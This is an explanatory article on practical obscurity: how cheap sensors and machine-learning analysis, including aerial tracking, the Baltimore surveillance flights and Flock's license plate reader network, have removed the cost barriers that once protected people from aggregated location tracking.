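# AI analysis of sensor data and the end of practical obscurity

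## What practical obscurity is and how cost protected it

Practical obscurity is the protection people have when facts about them are not secret but take too much work or money to find and connect. For most of history it covered nearly everything a person did outside the home. Cheap sensors and software that analyzes their output have removed much of that work and expense. Police forces, companies, judges and civil liberties groups disagree about whether the law should replace the lost protection.

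An ordinary day illustrates the protection. A woman pulls out of her driveway at 7:30, and a neighbor's doorbell camera and then a traffic camera film her car. She buys coffee from a barista who knows her order but not her surname, then parks outside a clinic, where a man walking his dog notices the car. After work she goes to a union meeting. Throughout the day, her phone connects to one cell tower after another. Each sighting, meaning a record that places a person, vehicle or device at a place and time, reveals little on its own. A location trace, the time-ordered series of her sightings, would reveal a medical appointment, a political commitment and when her house is empty.

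Until recently, assembling that trace was rarely practical. The barista and the dog walker did not know each other and soon forgot what they had seen. Camera owners kept separate tapes and recorded over them. An investigator who wanted the whole day would have needed to find each witness and collect and watch each tape, and few people were worth that much trouble. Combining many observations that each reveal little into a record that reveals much is usually called aggregation.

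In August 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, described how government operators of a good enough camera could log the packages on one man's porch, his departures and returns, his dog walks, and the time his children leave for school. The man had argued for such cameras, saying they would deter crime and eventually bring fewer people into the criminal justice system.

### The Reporters Committee case

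The term "practical obscurity" entered American law through the 1989 Supreme Court case *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family under the Freedom of Information Act. A Pennsylvania commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business controlled by organized crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released its records on three of the Medicos after they died but refused to release any on the fourth, Charles Medico.

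The journalists wanted his "rap sheet", the FBI's summary of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonment. The FBI held such summaries on more than 24 million people. Most of the entries were public somewhere, since courts record arrests and convictions openly. The journalists asked only for the parts in the public record, and a federal appeals court had held that a person's privacy interest in such material was minimal at best.

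All nine justices voted to reverse. In the Court's opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), Justice John Paul Stevens saw "a vast difference" between the records that a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations might turn up and a computerized summary in a single place. He reasoned that because the government had spent money preparing and indexing the files, their contents could not already have been freely available, and that nobody would have needed the statute to get them if they had been. He also pointed out that 47 states restricted access to their own criminal-history summaries even though the individual events were on the public record. The Court adopted the phrase "practical obscurity" from the government, which had used it for what a rap sheet's contents would lose on release. In *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015), the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the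 philosopher Evan Selinger draw attention to Stevens's observation that computers store what people would otherwise have forgotten long before the subject turned 80, the age at which the FBI discarded a rap sheet.

The ruling was narrower than the phrase "practical obscurity" suggests. It interpreted a privacy exemption in one statute, not the Constitution, and it kept the summary only from the public. The FBI could still compile the files and share them with police, courts and, in some cases, banks. Justices Harry Blackmun and William Brennan agreed with the result but objected to a blanket rule, which would protect even a candidate for Congress with a recent conviction for tax fraud.

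The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) interpreted the case broadly, advising federal agencies that the privacy interest in a fact does not end just because the fact is available at some place and time. The department had won the case, and a broad reading gave agencies more room to withhold records. Courts were slower to extend the idea, and Hartzog and Selinger regard the decision as the idea's high point in American law.

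### Secrecy, anonymity and consent

Unlike a secret, which its owner has hidden, an obscure fact is known to other people. If Charles Medico had a criminal record, for example, clerks, police officers and anyone in the courtroom knew parts of it.

Anonymity means that observers do not know who a person is. It often goes together with obscurity, but either can exist alone. Everyone in the case knew Medico's name, but his record was still obscure. A phone's location trace with the owner's name removed is anonymous for the moment but not obscure, because it is complete and easy to search. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) add in *The Case for Online Obscurity* that people recognize one another by face, role and routine without exchanging names, as with a barista or a neighbor who walks her dog at a fixed hour.

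Obscurity does not require consent, which is agreement to a particular use of information. The dog walker forgot the car of the woman outside the clinic because he had no reason to remember it, not because she asked him to. In *Why You Can No Longer Get Lost in the Crowd*, Hartzog and Selinger (2019) argue that lawmakers who focus on "consent" and "secrecy" end up defending terms of service that nobody can read.

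The fuller theory begins with how few people anyone knows. Hartzog and Stutzman draw on the evolutionary biologist Robin Dunbar, who estimated that a person can maintain about 150 relationships and recognize about 2,000 people. Researchers dispute the figures, but on any count most encounters outside the home take place between strangers. Hartzog and Stutzman then define information on the internet as obscure when it lacks one or more of four properties:

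- search visibility: a search can find it
- unprotected access: no password or similar barrier stands in the way
- identification: the observer can tell whom it concerns
- clarity: the observer can make sense of it

The test was designed for the web, but it also works well for sensor data. A photograph of a car outside a clinic, stored on a shop owner's hard drive, lacks all four factors: search visibility, open access, identification and clarity. Software that reads the license plate makes the picture searchable. A shared police network opens access to it, and a vehicle registry supplies the name. A month of similar photographs adds clarity, because eight visits suggest a course of treatment in a way that one visit does not.

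Hartzog and Selinger argue that when information is hard to get or interpret, only people who think it worth the expense will go after it. The difficulty makes a search less likely but not impossible. It deters the idle and the mildly curious, but does little against a determined pursuer with money. They cite the legal scholar Harry Surden, who calls such costs "structural rights" because they restrain unwanted conduct much as a law would, and so leave legislators with no reason to pass one. When a new technology removes the cost, the restraint disappears even though legislators never voted to remove it.

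### The objection that public means public

Many lawyers and police officials reject this idea. They argue that anyone may watch what a person does on a street, remember it and tell others. Police in Tampa used this argument in 2001 to defend scanning faces with cameras at the Super Bowl. The media law scholar Jane Kirtley applied it to the 1989 decision, saying that moving a record from paper to a computer changes how hard it is to retrieve but should not change its public nature. The legal scholar Heidi Reamer Anderson holds that defenders of obscurity exaggerate the harm of exposure and undercount its benefits.

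Hartzog (2019), in *The Public Information Fallacy*, replies that nobody knows what "public" means, because neither law nor policy has a set definition. A road is public, but a shopping mall or a shared office is harder to classify. In the Medico case, "public" described both a folder in a county courthouse and an entry in a national index. Kirtley is right that the content was identical, but the disagreement is about whether privacy depends only on content or also on how many people would bother to look.

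The reply shows that visibility alone doesn't make something free for any use. It doesn't establish how much obscurity a society should keep, and Anderson's point has force on that question. Cost hindered a reporter with a fair question about defense contracts as much as it hindered a prying landlord, and it protected people least from whoever had the most money to spend on investigating them. Public expectations are a poor guide to the right amount of obscurity because they change. The law review article *Privacy Nicks* (2024) describes how people get used to small losses of privacy, such as those from cameras and sensors in doorbells, glasses and watches, until much closer observation feels normal.

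### The price of following someone

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates what US federal agents would pay per hour to keep one person under continuous watch by different methods. An FBI agent's salary, benefits and extra pay for long hours came to $130,962 a year, or about $50 an hour over 2,600 working hours. One agent on foot soon loses the target or attracts notice, so covert surveillance takes a "box" of about five agents who cover every direction and take turns following the target.

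The figures below are historical. The wages date from around 2013, and the phone prices are what carriers charged police in 2009.

| Method | Per hour over 1 day | Per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot, covert | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Two agents in one car | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| Five cars, covert | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
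| One car following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the target's car | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The cost of following someone in person rises with every hour because agents must be present the whole time. The beeper, a transmitter whose signal agents follow from a nearby car, reduced the team but still required two agents on the road. With GPS, labor no longer increases with the length of the surveillance. Two agents spend an hour installing the device and an hour removing it, which costs $200, and the tracking service costs $40 a month. Four weeks of GPS tracking therefore costs $240, while pursuit with five cars would cost 770 times as much.

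Following people in person takes many agents as well as money. The FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use in early 2012. Bankston and Soltani calculate that following that many targets in person would take 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 special agents the bureau employed. Even that number is too low, because it assumes every agent works around the clock. With the 50-hour week that their wage figure assumes, the job would take about 50,000 agents.

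These are rough estimates, published with an invitation to correct them. They leave out the cost of equipment, which makes GPS look somewhat cheaper than it was. They also leave out the labor of reviewing what the agents or devices collected, which was the larger expense for cameras.

### Five steps that used to take people

Turning observations into knowledge about a person takes five steps: collecting, storing, searching, linking and drawing conclusions. The table gives costs only for collecting. Storing required tapes, shelves and an index, which the FBI paid for to keep its rap-sheet files.

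Searching video used to require a person to watch it. One hundred cameras record 16,800 hours of footage in a week. Watching it all at normal speed would take one person, working an FBI agent's 2,600 hours a year, about six and a half years and cost $840,000 at the $50 hourly wage. Software now does that viewing for a small fraction of that cost.

Linking means working out which sightings are of the same person, and then who that person is. If 1,000 people pass each of two cameras, there are a million possible pairs to compare. Drawing conclusions means noticing, for example, that a car is parked outside a clinic every other Tuesday, and inferring why.

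The price of a finished record is the sum of all five costs, so one expensive step was enough to keep a person obscure. Cheap cameras alone therefore changed less than one would expect from how many there were, because most footage went unwatched.

Machine learning reduced the cost of the last three steps. To recognize license plates, programmers start with a model, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, rather than writing rules for what a plate looks like. They run the model on example images that people have already labeled. A training procedure compares the model's output with the labels and adjusts the values to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the model gives mostly correct answers on new images. With sensor data, such models detect, match and predict.

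Detection software labels the objects in an image, such as a face or a red pickup, and marks where each one is, with a score for the model's confidence. Other software reads license plates. This turns hours of video into rows of text giving time, place, plate and color, and a database can search millions of these rows in seconds.

To compare the million pairs, a model converts each picture of a face or vehicle into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar things get similar numbers. A computer then measures the distance between lists and reports a match when the distance is below a threshold. Cross-camera matching, which recognizes the same person or vehicle in pictures from different cameras, works this way. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones, and searching a larger database produces more false matches. If a system wrongly accepts one comparison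 in 100,000, a search for one face among a million stored faces will return about ten wrong people, whether or not the right person is in the database.

Predicting means estimating something the data do not contain, such as where a phone will be on Monday morning or which address is its owner's home. A simple prediction requires only counting. If a phone spent 45 of the last 50 weeknights in one building, its owner probably lives there. This estimate is right for most people, but it would be wrong for a nurse who works nights at a hospital.

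Police already use these functions together in real-time crime centers, control rooms that combine cameras, plate readers, gunshot sensors and emergency calls. The law review article *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes video analytics, software of this kind running on camera feeds, as the core of these centers. License plate readers photograph passing vehicles and turn plates and vehicle features into searchable records. The Flaw, an online publication critical of the industry, reports that the largest network, run by Flock Safety, scans twenty billion vehicles a month and, within seconds, adds each scan to a nationwide database, generates matches and alerts officers.

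## Wide-area aerial imagery

Wide-area motion imagery consists of repeated aerial pictures of a whole district or city, which people or software can use to follow everything that moves. A license plate reader records a car only as it passes, but an aircraft overhead can record the whole trip. Because the aircraft records everyone in view, an investigator can pick a target days later.

### How an aircraft records a city

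Engineers mount many cameras on a plane and point each at a different patch of ground, because no ordinary camera can cover a city and still show individual cars. A computer joins the pictures into one large image, corrects the distortion caused by lenses, hills and the tilt of the plane, and lays the result over a street map. The plane circles while the cameras take new pictures about once a second or faster, and computers on the ground store the frames. After a shooting, an analyst can find the gunman, play the frames backward to see where he came from, and then forward to see where he went.

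The level of detail depends on the ground distance per pixel, which is the width of the square of ground that one pixel covers. The same number determines the area:

area = number of pixels × (ground distance per pixel)²

If each pixel of a 1.8-billion-pixel sensor covers a 15-centimeter square of ground, the whole image covers about 40 square kilometers (1.8 billion × 0.0225 square meters). At 30 centimeters per pixel, it would cover about 160 square kilometers, but each car would take up a quarter as many pixels.

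In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding a sensor called ARGUS-IS. According to *A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas*, the Predator drones of the time could show either a small area in detail or a large area coarsely. ARGUS-IS combined 368 five-megapixel imaging chips, arranged in four mosaics behind four sets of lenses. Every chip has a border that records no light, so a single mosaic would have left gaps in the picture.

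sUAS News' *Autonomous Real-time Ground Ubiquitous Surveillance* (2010) puts the output at more than 27 billion pixels a second, at 15 frames a second. At one byte per pixel, that is about 97 terabytes an hour before compression. The aircraft therefore needed a powerful processing system on board. According to Silicon Chip's *The Amazing ARGUS-IS Surveillance System*, the sensor first flew in February 2010. In July 2014 the Air Force put it into service inside Gorgon Stare, a pod of wide-area cameras under an MQ-9 Reaper drone.

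### From moving dots to tracks

A person can follow a car through these images by clicking on it in each frame. Software tracks vehicles by aligning the images, detecting them, linking the detections and filling the gaps.

Alignment compensates for the aircraft's movement. The software matches fixed features, such as roofs and road edges, in successive frames and shifts the images until those features line up. Anything that still changes position between frames is probably moving.

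Detection is hard because the objects are tiny. For years researchers tested their methods on a recording made in 2009 at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020) describes it as 13 minutes of video from six stitched sensors, covering about 35 square kilometers at 1.25 frames a second. At the resolution used in that paper, a vehicle is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. *Exploring Local Context for Multi-target Tracking in Wide Area Aerial Surveillance* (2016) reviews older methods that subtract one aligned frame from another and treat any difference as a vehicle. These methods merge neighboring cars into one blob and miss cars that have stopped at a light. The neural network in *HM-Net* (2021) detects stationary vehicles as well as moving ones.

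Linking means deciding which dot in one frame is the same car as which dot in the next. At 1.25 frames a second, a car going 50 kilometers an hour moves about 11 meters between frames, more than twice its length. Its old and new positions don't overlap, and the nearest dot may be a different car. *Vehicle Tracking in Wide Area Motion Imagery via Stochastic Progressive Association* (2017) describes software that scores each possible track, with higher scores for less plausible movement. The software looks for the set of tracks with the lowest total score, using each detection at most once. Considering more frames at a time makes implausible movement easier to spot, but the number of possible tracks grows quickly. With 100 cars in view, there are 10,000 possible pairs across two frames and 100 million possible chains across four.

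Track repair fills gaps where the camera loses sight of a car, such as under bridges or trees. *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026) describes software that repairs drone-recorded tracks cut by bridges. The software first matches the cars that went under a bridge with those that came out. It then fills in the hidden stretch with a path that fits both the speed of the surrounding traffic and the way a car can physically move. The filled-in stretch is an estimate, so an investigator who relies on a track needs to know which parts the camera recorded.

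Cars usually remain visible at a junction, but similar ones stop side by side and leave in different directions, so good tracking has to keep each car matched to its own track through the stop. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes how software can then flag unusual tracks for an operator. If the operator agrees that one may be a threat, a nearby zoom camera gives a closer view from the side.

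### Why long tracks break

Tracking software can lose a car at any bridge, tree or busy junction. If it gets 98% of these points right and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of following a car through 50 of them without a mistake. At 99%, the chance is 61%. To follow 90% of cars through all 50 points, the software would need to be right 99.8% of the time at each one.

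In practice, tracking errors are not independent, because a white sedan is harder to follow than a yellow bus wherever they go. When a track ends, the analyst knows that it is incomplete, but a track that jumps to another white sedan continues smoothly and may lead police to the wrong driver.

Researchers report these errors with two main scores. MOTA is 100% minus the missed objects, false detections and identity switches, counted as a share of all the true objects in all frames. IDF1 measures how consistently the software gave the same object the same identity, and a perfect score is also 100%. The 2016 to 2021 results on the Ohio recording are out of date, so the table gives newer results for drone video, from *Tracking the Unstable* (2025), and for satellite video, from *DeTracker* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

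| Test footage | MOTA | IDF1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video, UAVDT dataset | 55.1% | 74.7% |
| Drone video, VT-MOT-UAV dataset (people and vehicles, changing light) | 31.8% | 52.7% |
| Satellite video, simulated slow camera drift | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| Satellite video, simulated fast camera drift | 52.4% | 63.8% |
| Satellite video, real camera movement | 45.3% | 67.8% |

IDF1 is a better guide than MOTA to whether a location trace can be trusted, because MOTA counts each identity switch once, however much of the later track it spoils. On the real satellite video, Chen and colleagues' software made 8,200 errors, only 182 of them identity switches. Camera movement also remains a problem for tracking from drones. *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026) tested leading trackers on 42 video sequences from fast-maneuvering drones and found that they struggled both to detect objects and to link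 them across frames.

### The Baltimore program

The best-documented civilian use of wide-area imagery was in Baltimore, where analysts tracked movements by hand. Police first tried it in 2016 without telling the public. According to Baltimore Fishbowl, a Cessna made 64 flights that summer and took more than 758,000 images, which police used in briefings on 105 cases. The National Policing Institute (2017) concluded that the method could potentially solve more crimes at lower cost but needed more rigorous evaluation. By then the press had revealed the flights, and a public outcry had ended them.

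The police department announced a second attempt in December 2019, this time openly. Persistent Surveillance Systems, an Ohio company, flew the planes from May 1 to October 31, 2020, with funding from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization. The contract limited flights to daylight hours and investigations to murders, attempted murders, shootings with injuries, armed robberies and carjackings.

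**Area and hours.** Each plane took one picture a second, covering about 32 square miles (83 square kilometers). The plan was to cover about 90% of the city for some twelve hours a day. The company began with one plane, added a second almost two months later and never flew the planned third. The Policing Project (2020), a group at New York University School of Law that audited the program for the city, found that 99% of flights in the first five months followed two of the four planned orbits, over east and west Baltimore. In all, the planes recorded 1,916.6 hours and about 6.7 million images.

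Police and the company described the camera's resolution as one pixel per person. The audit states that each pixel covered 1.45 square feet, but at that size the camera's 268 million pixels would cover only about 14 square miles. The 1.45 is probably the width of a pixel in feet when the planes flew low and covered a smaller area. Over 32 square miles, each pixel would be about 56 centimeters wide, close to the half meter that the company advertised.

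At that scale a person was one to a few pixels, too few for analysts to make out a face or skin color. A car was 15 to 20 pixels, enough to show its color, general shape and sometimes a sunroof. Even one pixel could be useful. In one homicide, a suspect's clothing appeared lighter than the asphalt before the killing and darker afterward, and street cameras later confirmed that he had changed clothes. The company chose the low resolution, which the technology did not require, because it preferred area to detail. It programmed a limit into its software, partly to answer privacy concerns.

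The company employed 25 to 30 trackers and analysts. A tracker clicked on a dot, moved to the next frame and clicked again, adding notes such as "subject parks near" an address. Following one person through an hour of images took at least two hours. Trackers earned $12 to $17 an hour, so two hours of work cost $24 to $34 in wages. Bankston and Soltani estimated that five agents following someone on foot for an hour would cost $250.

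The planes cost far more than the trackers, but the cost did not rise with the number of people recorded. The city's initial funding request was $3.69 million, or about $1,900 per hour of imagery. For that hourly rate, the city could have paid for about seven of Bankston and Soltani's five-car teams, each following one person. The planes recorded everyone outdoors across dozens of square kilometers, and the company had enough staff to fill every police request.

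**Joining tracks to street sensors.** The planes could show where a dot went but not who it was. Police already had license plate readers and street cameras, each with a view of nearly two blocks. The company's software showed the second a track passed a camera, so an analyst could go straight to that moment instead of watching hours of video. One person passed more than 70 cameras. In another case, an aerial track led detectives to a shop's private camera, which had recorded the suspect's face. They identified him with face recognition software and caught him.

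A detective could also start with a known car, look it up in the plate reader database, and give an analyst the time and place of a sighting. The analyst would then follow the car forward and backward from there. This let analysts track people over several days, even though the planes did not fly at night. One report listed 11 stops that a car made on July 17, 18 and 22, although there were no aerial images for the three days in between. The company limited each such request to four days.

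The city had told the public and the courts that analysts would follow people to and from crime scenes. The audit found that police also sent "Supplemental Requests" for surveillance that did not start at a crime scene. One asked analysts to watch the home of the mother of a person of interest and record the vehicles coming and going. The Policing Project argued that these requests removed an important check. An auditor can easily confirm that a track began at a reported shooting but cannot easily review a detective's reason for choosing a house.

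The contract set a 45-day retention period for imagery that no investigation needed. But a single request about a crime led the company to keep that day's images of the entire area indefinitely, and police made requests on most days. In January 2021 the police and the company deleted most of the collection but kept 14.2% of the images, according to *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the federal appeals decision in which the Fourth Circuit held the program unconstitutional. The remaining images showed the areas around movements tracked in 200 cases, about 150 of which were still open.

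The Baltimore Police Department's *Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Pilot Program Mid Term Review* (2020) counted 981 target crimes, the ones the planes were meant to help solve, up to August 20. Only 117 of them happened under a plane's cameras. The company worked on 107 cases, including some that began with Supplemental Requests. The review compares the cases that had led to an arrest by then.

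| Crime | Arrests in cases the program worked on | Arrests in other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 16 of 99 (16.2%) |
| Shooting | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 20 of 197 (10.2%) |
| Armed robbery | 4 of 46 (8.7%) | 66 of 448 (14.7%) |
| Carjacking | 3 of 12 (25.0%) | 22 of 130 (16.9%) |
| All | 19 of 107 (17.8%) | 124 of 874 (14.2%) |

If the program had made no difference, chance would still produce an overall gap this large about one time in three. The cases also differ in other ways. For example, many of those without aerial evidence happened at night.

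The independent evaluation was somewhat more favorable. RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small Improvements* (2021) excluded crimes that police solved within a day, since those rarely need aerial evidence. Among the rest, the clearance rate was 7 percentage points higher for cases with aerial evidence than for similar cases without it, a statistically significant difference. RAND estimated that the program may have helped solve 11 additional serious crimes in six months. Based on the initial funding request, that would be about $335,000 per additional crime solved.

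RAND did not conclude that the program was effective. Criminals might have waited until dark, and work on aerial cases might have taken detectives away from other cases or saved them time. RAND planned to assess those citywide effects in a later study. Arnold Ventures paid for both the flights and the evaluation.

Residents were less hostile than the 2016 outcry would suggest. The University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support* (2020) describes a survey of almost 850 residents that found some support. Police had received 63 complaints by September, 43 of them about noise. The new mayor opposed the program, and the city ended the contract in February 2021.

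### Drones, border aircraft, aerostats and satellites

Many US police departments now send small drones to emergency calls, where each drone gives a close view of one scene. A 4K video frame has about 8.3 million pixels, so at the 15 centimeters per pixel of ARGUS-IS it covers less than a fifth of a square kilometer. Matching the area of ARGUS-IS would take more than 200 drones. A drone can fly lower or zoom in to show more detail, but identifying people from the air is harder than from a fixed camera. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) attributes the difficulty to distance, altitude and camera movement.

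Several drones can follow traffic over a longer distance if their software passes each car from one view to the next. Ye, Kyrkou and Kolios (2026), in *A Topology-Aware Spatiotemporal Handover Framework for Continuous Multi-UAV Tracking*, tested this on city roads in Cyprus. Matching cars by appearance succeeded only 74.1% of the time, because grilles and wheels are invisible from directly above and one white car looks like another. Their method ignores appearance and uses the overlap between neighboring drones' views. When a car enters the overlap, the software records the time and the car's position across the width of the road, then gives the same identity to the car that appears in the next view at about the same time and position. This worked 99.8% of the time in continuous traffic.

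That is the rate needed to follow 90% of cars through 50 ambiguous points. However, the test covered only cars passing between overlapping views, where both cameras can record a car at once. It did not measure how often the software lost a car under a tree or bridge. The method also depends on careful mapping of the overlap.

Larger border aircraft stay up longer and have much better zoom cameras. In June 2025, US Customs and Border Protection flew its Predator drones over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. These drones can follow a vehicle or a group from several kilometers up, but a camera zoomed in on one street doesn't capture the next.

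Aerostats, or tethered balloons, can watch the same area for days at a time. Those the agency has used along the southern border carry either radar, which detects low-flying aircraft but does not produce images of people, or zoom cameras like a drone's. Weather limits their use, and in March 2025 strong winds tore one loose from its site on the Texas coast.

Satellites can cover places that no police aircraft reaches. The satellite video that Chen and colleagues used has pixels 75 centimeters wide, so a typical car is about six pixels long and two or three wide, and a person is smaller than a pixel. Each frame covers only a little over one square kilometer. The sharpest commercial satellite photographs have pixels about 30 centimeters wide, which show cars clearly but not faces or license plates. Other commercial satellites photograph most of the world's land every day at 3 to 4 meters per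 pixel, so a car fills about one pixel or less.

Even frequent satellite passes do not produce a continuous record of movement, because a satellite in low orbit is out of range within minutes and clouds block ordinary cameras. Two sharp pictures taken a day apart can show that a car of the same color was in the same driveway both times, but not where it went in between.

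## Camera networks on the ground and searchable video

An aircraft can follow a car across a city but can't show whose car it is. A camera on a street pole can read the license plate or record the driver's face, but only within a few dozen meters. Baltimore's analysts combined the two kinds of footage by hand. Police now get much of the same result without a plane, using many ground cameras and software that turns their images into searchable records.

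### From a passing car to a database entry

A license plate reader usually sits on a pole and often runs on solar power. When a motion sensor detects an approaching vehicle, the camera takes a few still pictures. Flock Safety, the largest American supplier, uses infrared lamps to take pictures at night. Drivers cannot see infrared light, and plates reflect it back toward its source, which makes the characters stand out.

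Software then finds the plate in the picture and reads it. Older programs compared the outline of each character with stored shapes. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, writes in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026) that the company trains its models on plate designs from all 50 states, including designs with stacked or undersized characters, and retrains them every week. The output is the plate's characters, the issuing state and a confidence score.

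The same pictures also provide a description of the vehicle. A product sheet that Flock Safety supplied to a city lists body type, make, color, temporary plates, decals, bumper stickers and accessories. These features let an officer find a car whose plate is missing, covered or unknown.

The camera sends all this over the cellular network to the company's servers, which store it with the time and place. The servers also compare the plate and state with hotlists of wanted plates. Flock Safety's *National LPR Network* names the FBI, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and more than 19 state databases as sources. Customers can add their own lists. The product sheet shows sample alerts for a suspended student entering a campus and for a known sex offender. Misreads still lead to wrongful stops, although Langley says the system holds back low-confidence matches and an officer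 must check the plate by eye before stopping anyone.

Stored plate records can help police find a car when they don't know its plate number, which a hotlist requires. In December 2025 a gunman killed two people at Brown University, and investigators had a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates but no plate number. Gioino (2026), in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*, reports that Providence police searched the records of more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed 14 times since December 1. The pictures showed the plate number, which led police to a rental company, and they traced the suspect to a storage unit in New Hampshire in less than a week.

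License plate readers used to be expensive. Flock Safety (2025) puts the price of a traditional one at $10,000 to $40,000. Flock rents its cameras for roughly $3,000 a year each, including the software, so small towns and homeowners' associations can afford them.

### The size of the networks

In November 2025 the security researcher Joshua Michael found an access token on Flock's servers that worked without a login, and a month later he downloaded the company's device records. Some campaigners took them as proof that Flock had twice as many cameras as it admitted. DeFlock The USA's *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) corrected them, although the site opposes the cameras. The larger number included devices that Flock had planned or had already removed. The records list these devices in service:

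| Device | Number in service |
|---|---|
| License plate readers | 123,638 |
| Wing devices, which connect cameras that customers already own | 34,031 |
| Picard processing units | 21,817 |
| Raven sensors, which listen for gunshots | 15,807 |
| Condor video cameras | 13,231 |
| TalkDown units, through which an operator can speak | 725 |
| Drones and drone equipment | 84 |

Volunteers have independently mapped the cameras by walking or driving past them. By September 2026 their map showed 142,848 active plate readers, of which 115,062 were Flock's and about 27,800 (19%) were other brands. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) gives a similar split for August. Flock Safety's *Not all LPRs are created equal* claims that the company's network is ten times the size of its nearest competitor's, which is consistent with the map if no rival owns much more than 11,500 of the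 remaining cameras.

The map leaves out mobile readers. Motorola Solutions, Flock's best-known rival, owns a subsidiary that records license plates with cameras on tow trucks and repossession cars, which drive through parking lots and side streets that have no fixed readers. WIRED reported in 2024 that the subsidiary advertised more than 15 billion stored sightings. Flock clearly leads in fixed cameras, but its lead in the number of places covered is less certain.

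Flock's cameras record 20 billion plate reads a month, or about 5,300 per camera per day. That averages about 70 reads a month, or a little over two a day, for each of the country's roughly 285 million registered vehicles. The reads are very unevenly distributed, since a commuter may pass six cameras each way while a car in a rural county passes none.

Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) defends the readers on the grounds that they take still pictures at fixed points, cover a small fraction of a city's roads and don't show who was driving. That fairly describes one camera, but 70 sightings over a month are enough to show a regular commute, and the Nissan's 14 sightings were enough to find its driver. The location trace has far fewer points than one from an aircraft, but it covers a longer period and includes a plate number.

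The network may not keep growing at its past rate. Michael's download showed 83,427 planned devices, equal to 39% of those in service, but plans can change. According to Gioino, customers in 28 states ended 82 Flock contracts between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the last five months of that period. Langley told Gioino in August that the company was gaining customers ten times as fast as it was losing them. In December, however, Flock cut 391 jobs, about 28% of its staff, after growing more slowly than it had expected (ABC News, *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards*, 2026).

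### How local cameras become a national search

Without sharing, a town's cameras would show only who drove through that town. Flock's customers can open their records to chosen agencies, to a whole state or to the country. An officer can then search every camera whose owner has shared it with a single query. If the network's 4,800 police agencies had to arrange access pair by pair, they would need about 11.5 million agreements, which a single setting replaces. Sharing also removes the effort of calling another department, which used to limit such requests.

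Once the setting is on, the owner of a camera has little control over what outsiders search for. Flock Safety admitted in a letter to California agencies that out-of-state sharing had occurred in some communities there, and said it had turned off National Lookup, its nationwide search, for all of the state's agencies. In *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), the company promised to stop adding federal users to statewide or nationwide searches. But an excluded agency can still ask another agency to search for it. The Next Web (2026) reports that the ACLU found more than 1,400 searches that local officers in Denver had run on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

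Flock's latest answer, announced in August 2026, is a filter by type of offense. A city can let a neighboring city search its cameras for a stolen car or a missing person but block searches related to immigration. The filter relies on the reason the searching officer enters, so it does little to stop officers who give a false one. Langley also said that Flock would require a case code for every police search by the end of the year, except in emergencies, and would cut the default retention period from 30 days to seven. Existing customers keep their current period, and a short retention period in one city doesn't delete copies that another agency has made. The ACLU (2026) responded that many of the changes fall short.

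Several newer functions go beyond looking up plates. Flock Safety sells a tool called FreeForm that lets officers search in ordinary language, for example for a truck with a ladder rack and a particular sticker. It can also send an alert when a matching vehicle passes. Searches work as well for a campaign sticker as for a dented fender, so officers can use the tool to find people with certain opinions.

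Another function, Convoy Analysis, looks for vehicles that travel together. The software takes every sighting of a known car, lists the other plates that passed the same cameras shortly before or after, and ranks them by how often they recur. Suppose a car passes ten cameras in a city with 200,000 vehicles, and 20 other cars pass each camera within a minute of it. If traffic were random, the expected number of other cars appearing at least twice would be about 0.09, so almost any repeat would be meaningful. In practice, a neighbor who leaves for the same office park at the same time will also recur, and the ranking alone can't distinguish that neighbor from an accomplice.

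The network also includes private owners. According to Gioino, homeowners' associations made up more than 40% of Flock's business in its early years, and they and businesses can share their cameras with police. Wing devices add video cameras that owners bought for other purposes. Flock points out that its plate readers don't recognize faces and "cannot be queried to find people", but its Condor cameras film people. After Flock left some of them open to the internet, reporters from 404 Media watched one zoom in on a man rollerblading along a path in Brookhaven, Georgia, and follow him. Minutes later he appeared on the next exposed camera.

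### Searching video by description

A license plate can be stored as a few characters. Ordinary video is harder to search because it has no such label, so software has to create one.

Once software has detected and tracked the people, vehicles and bags in a video, other models describe each one. Some assign fixed labels, such as "white van" or "red hat", which go into a table. Others compute embeddings of the face, the clothed body or the gait (the way a person walks). Users can search the labels as they would search a spreadsheet. To search by face or body, they supply a picture, and the system returns the stored items with the closest embeddings.

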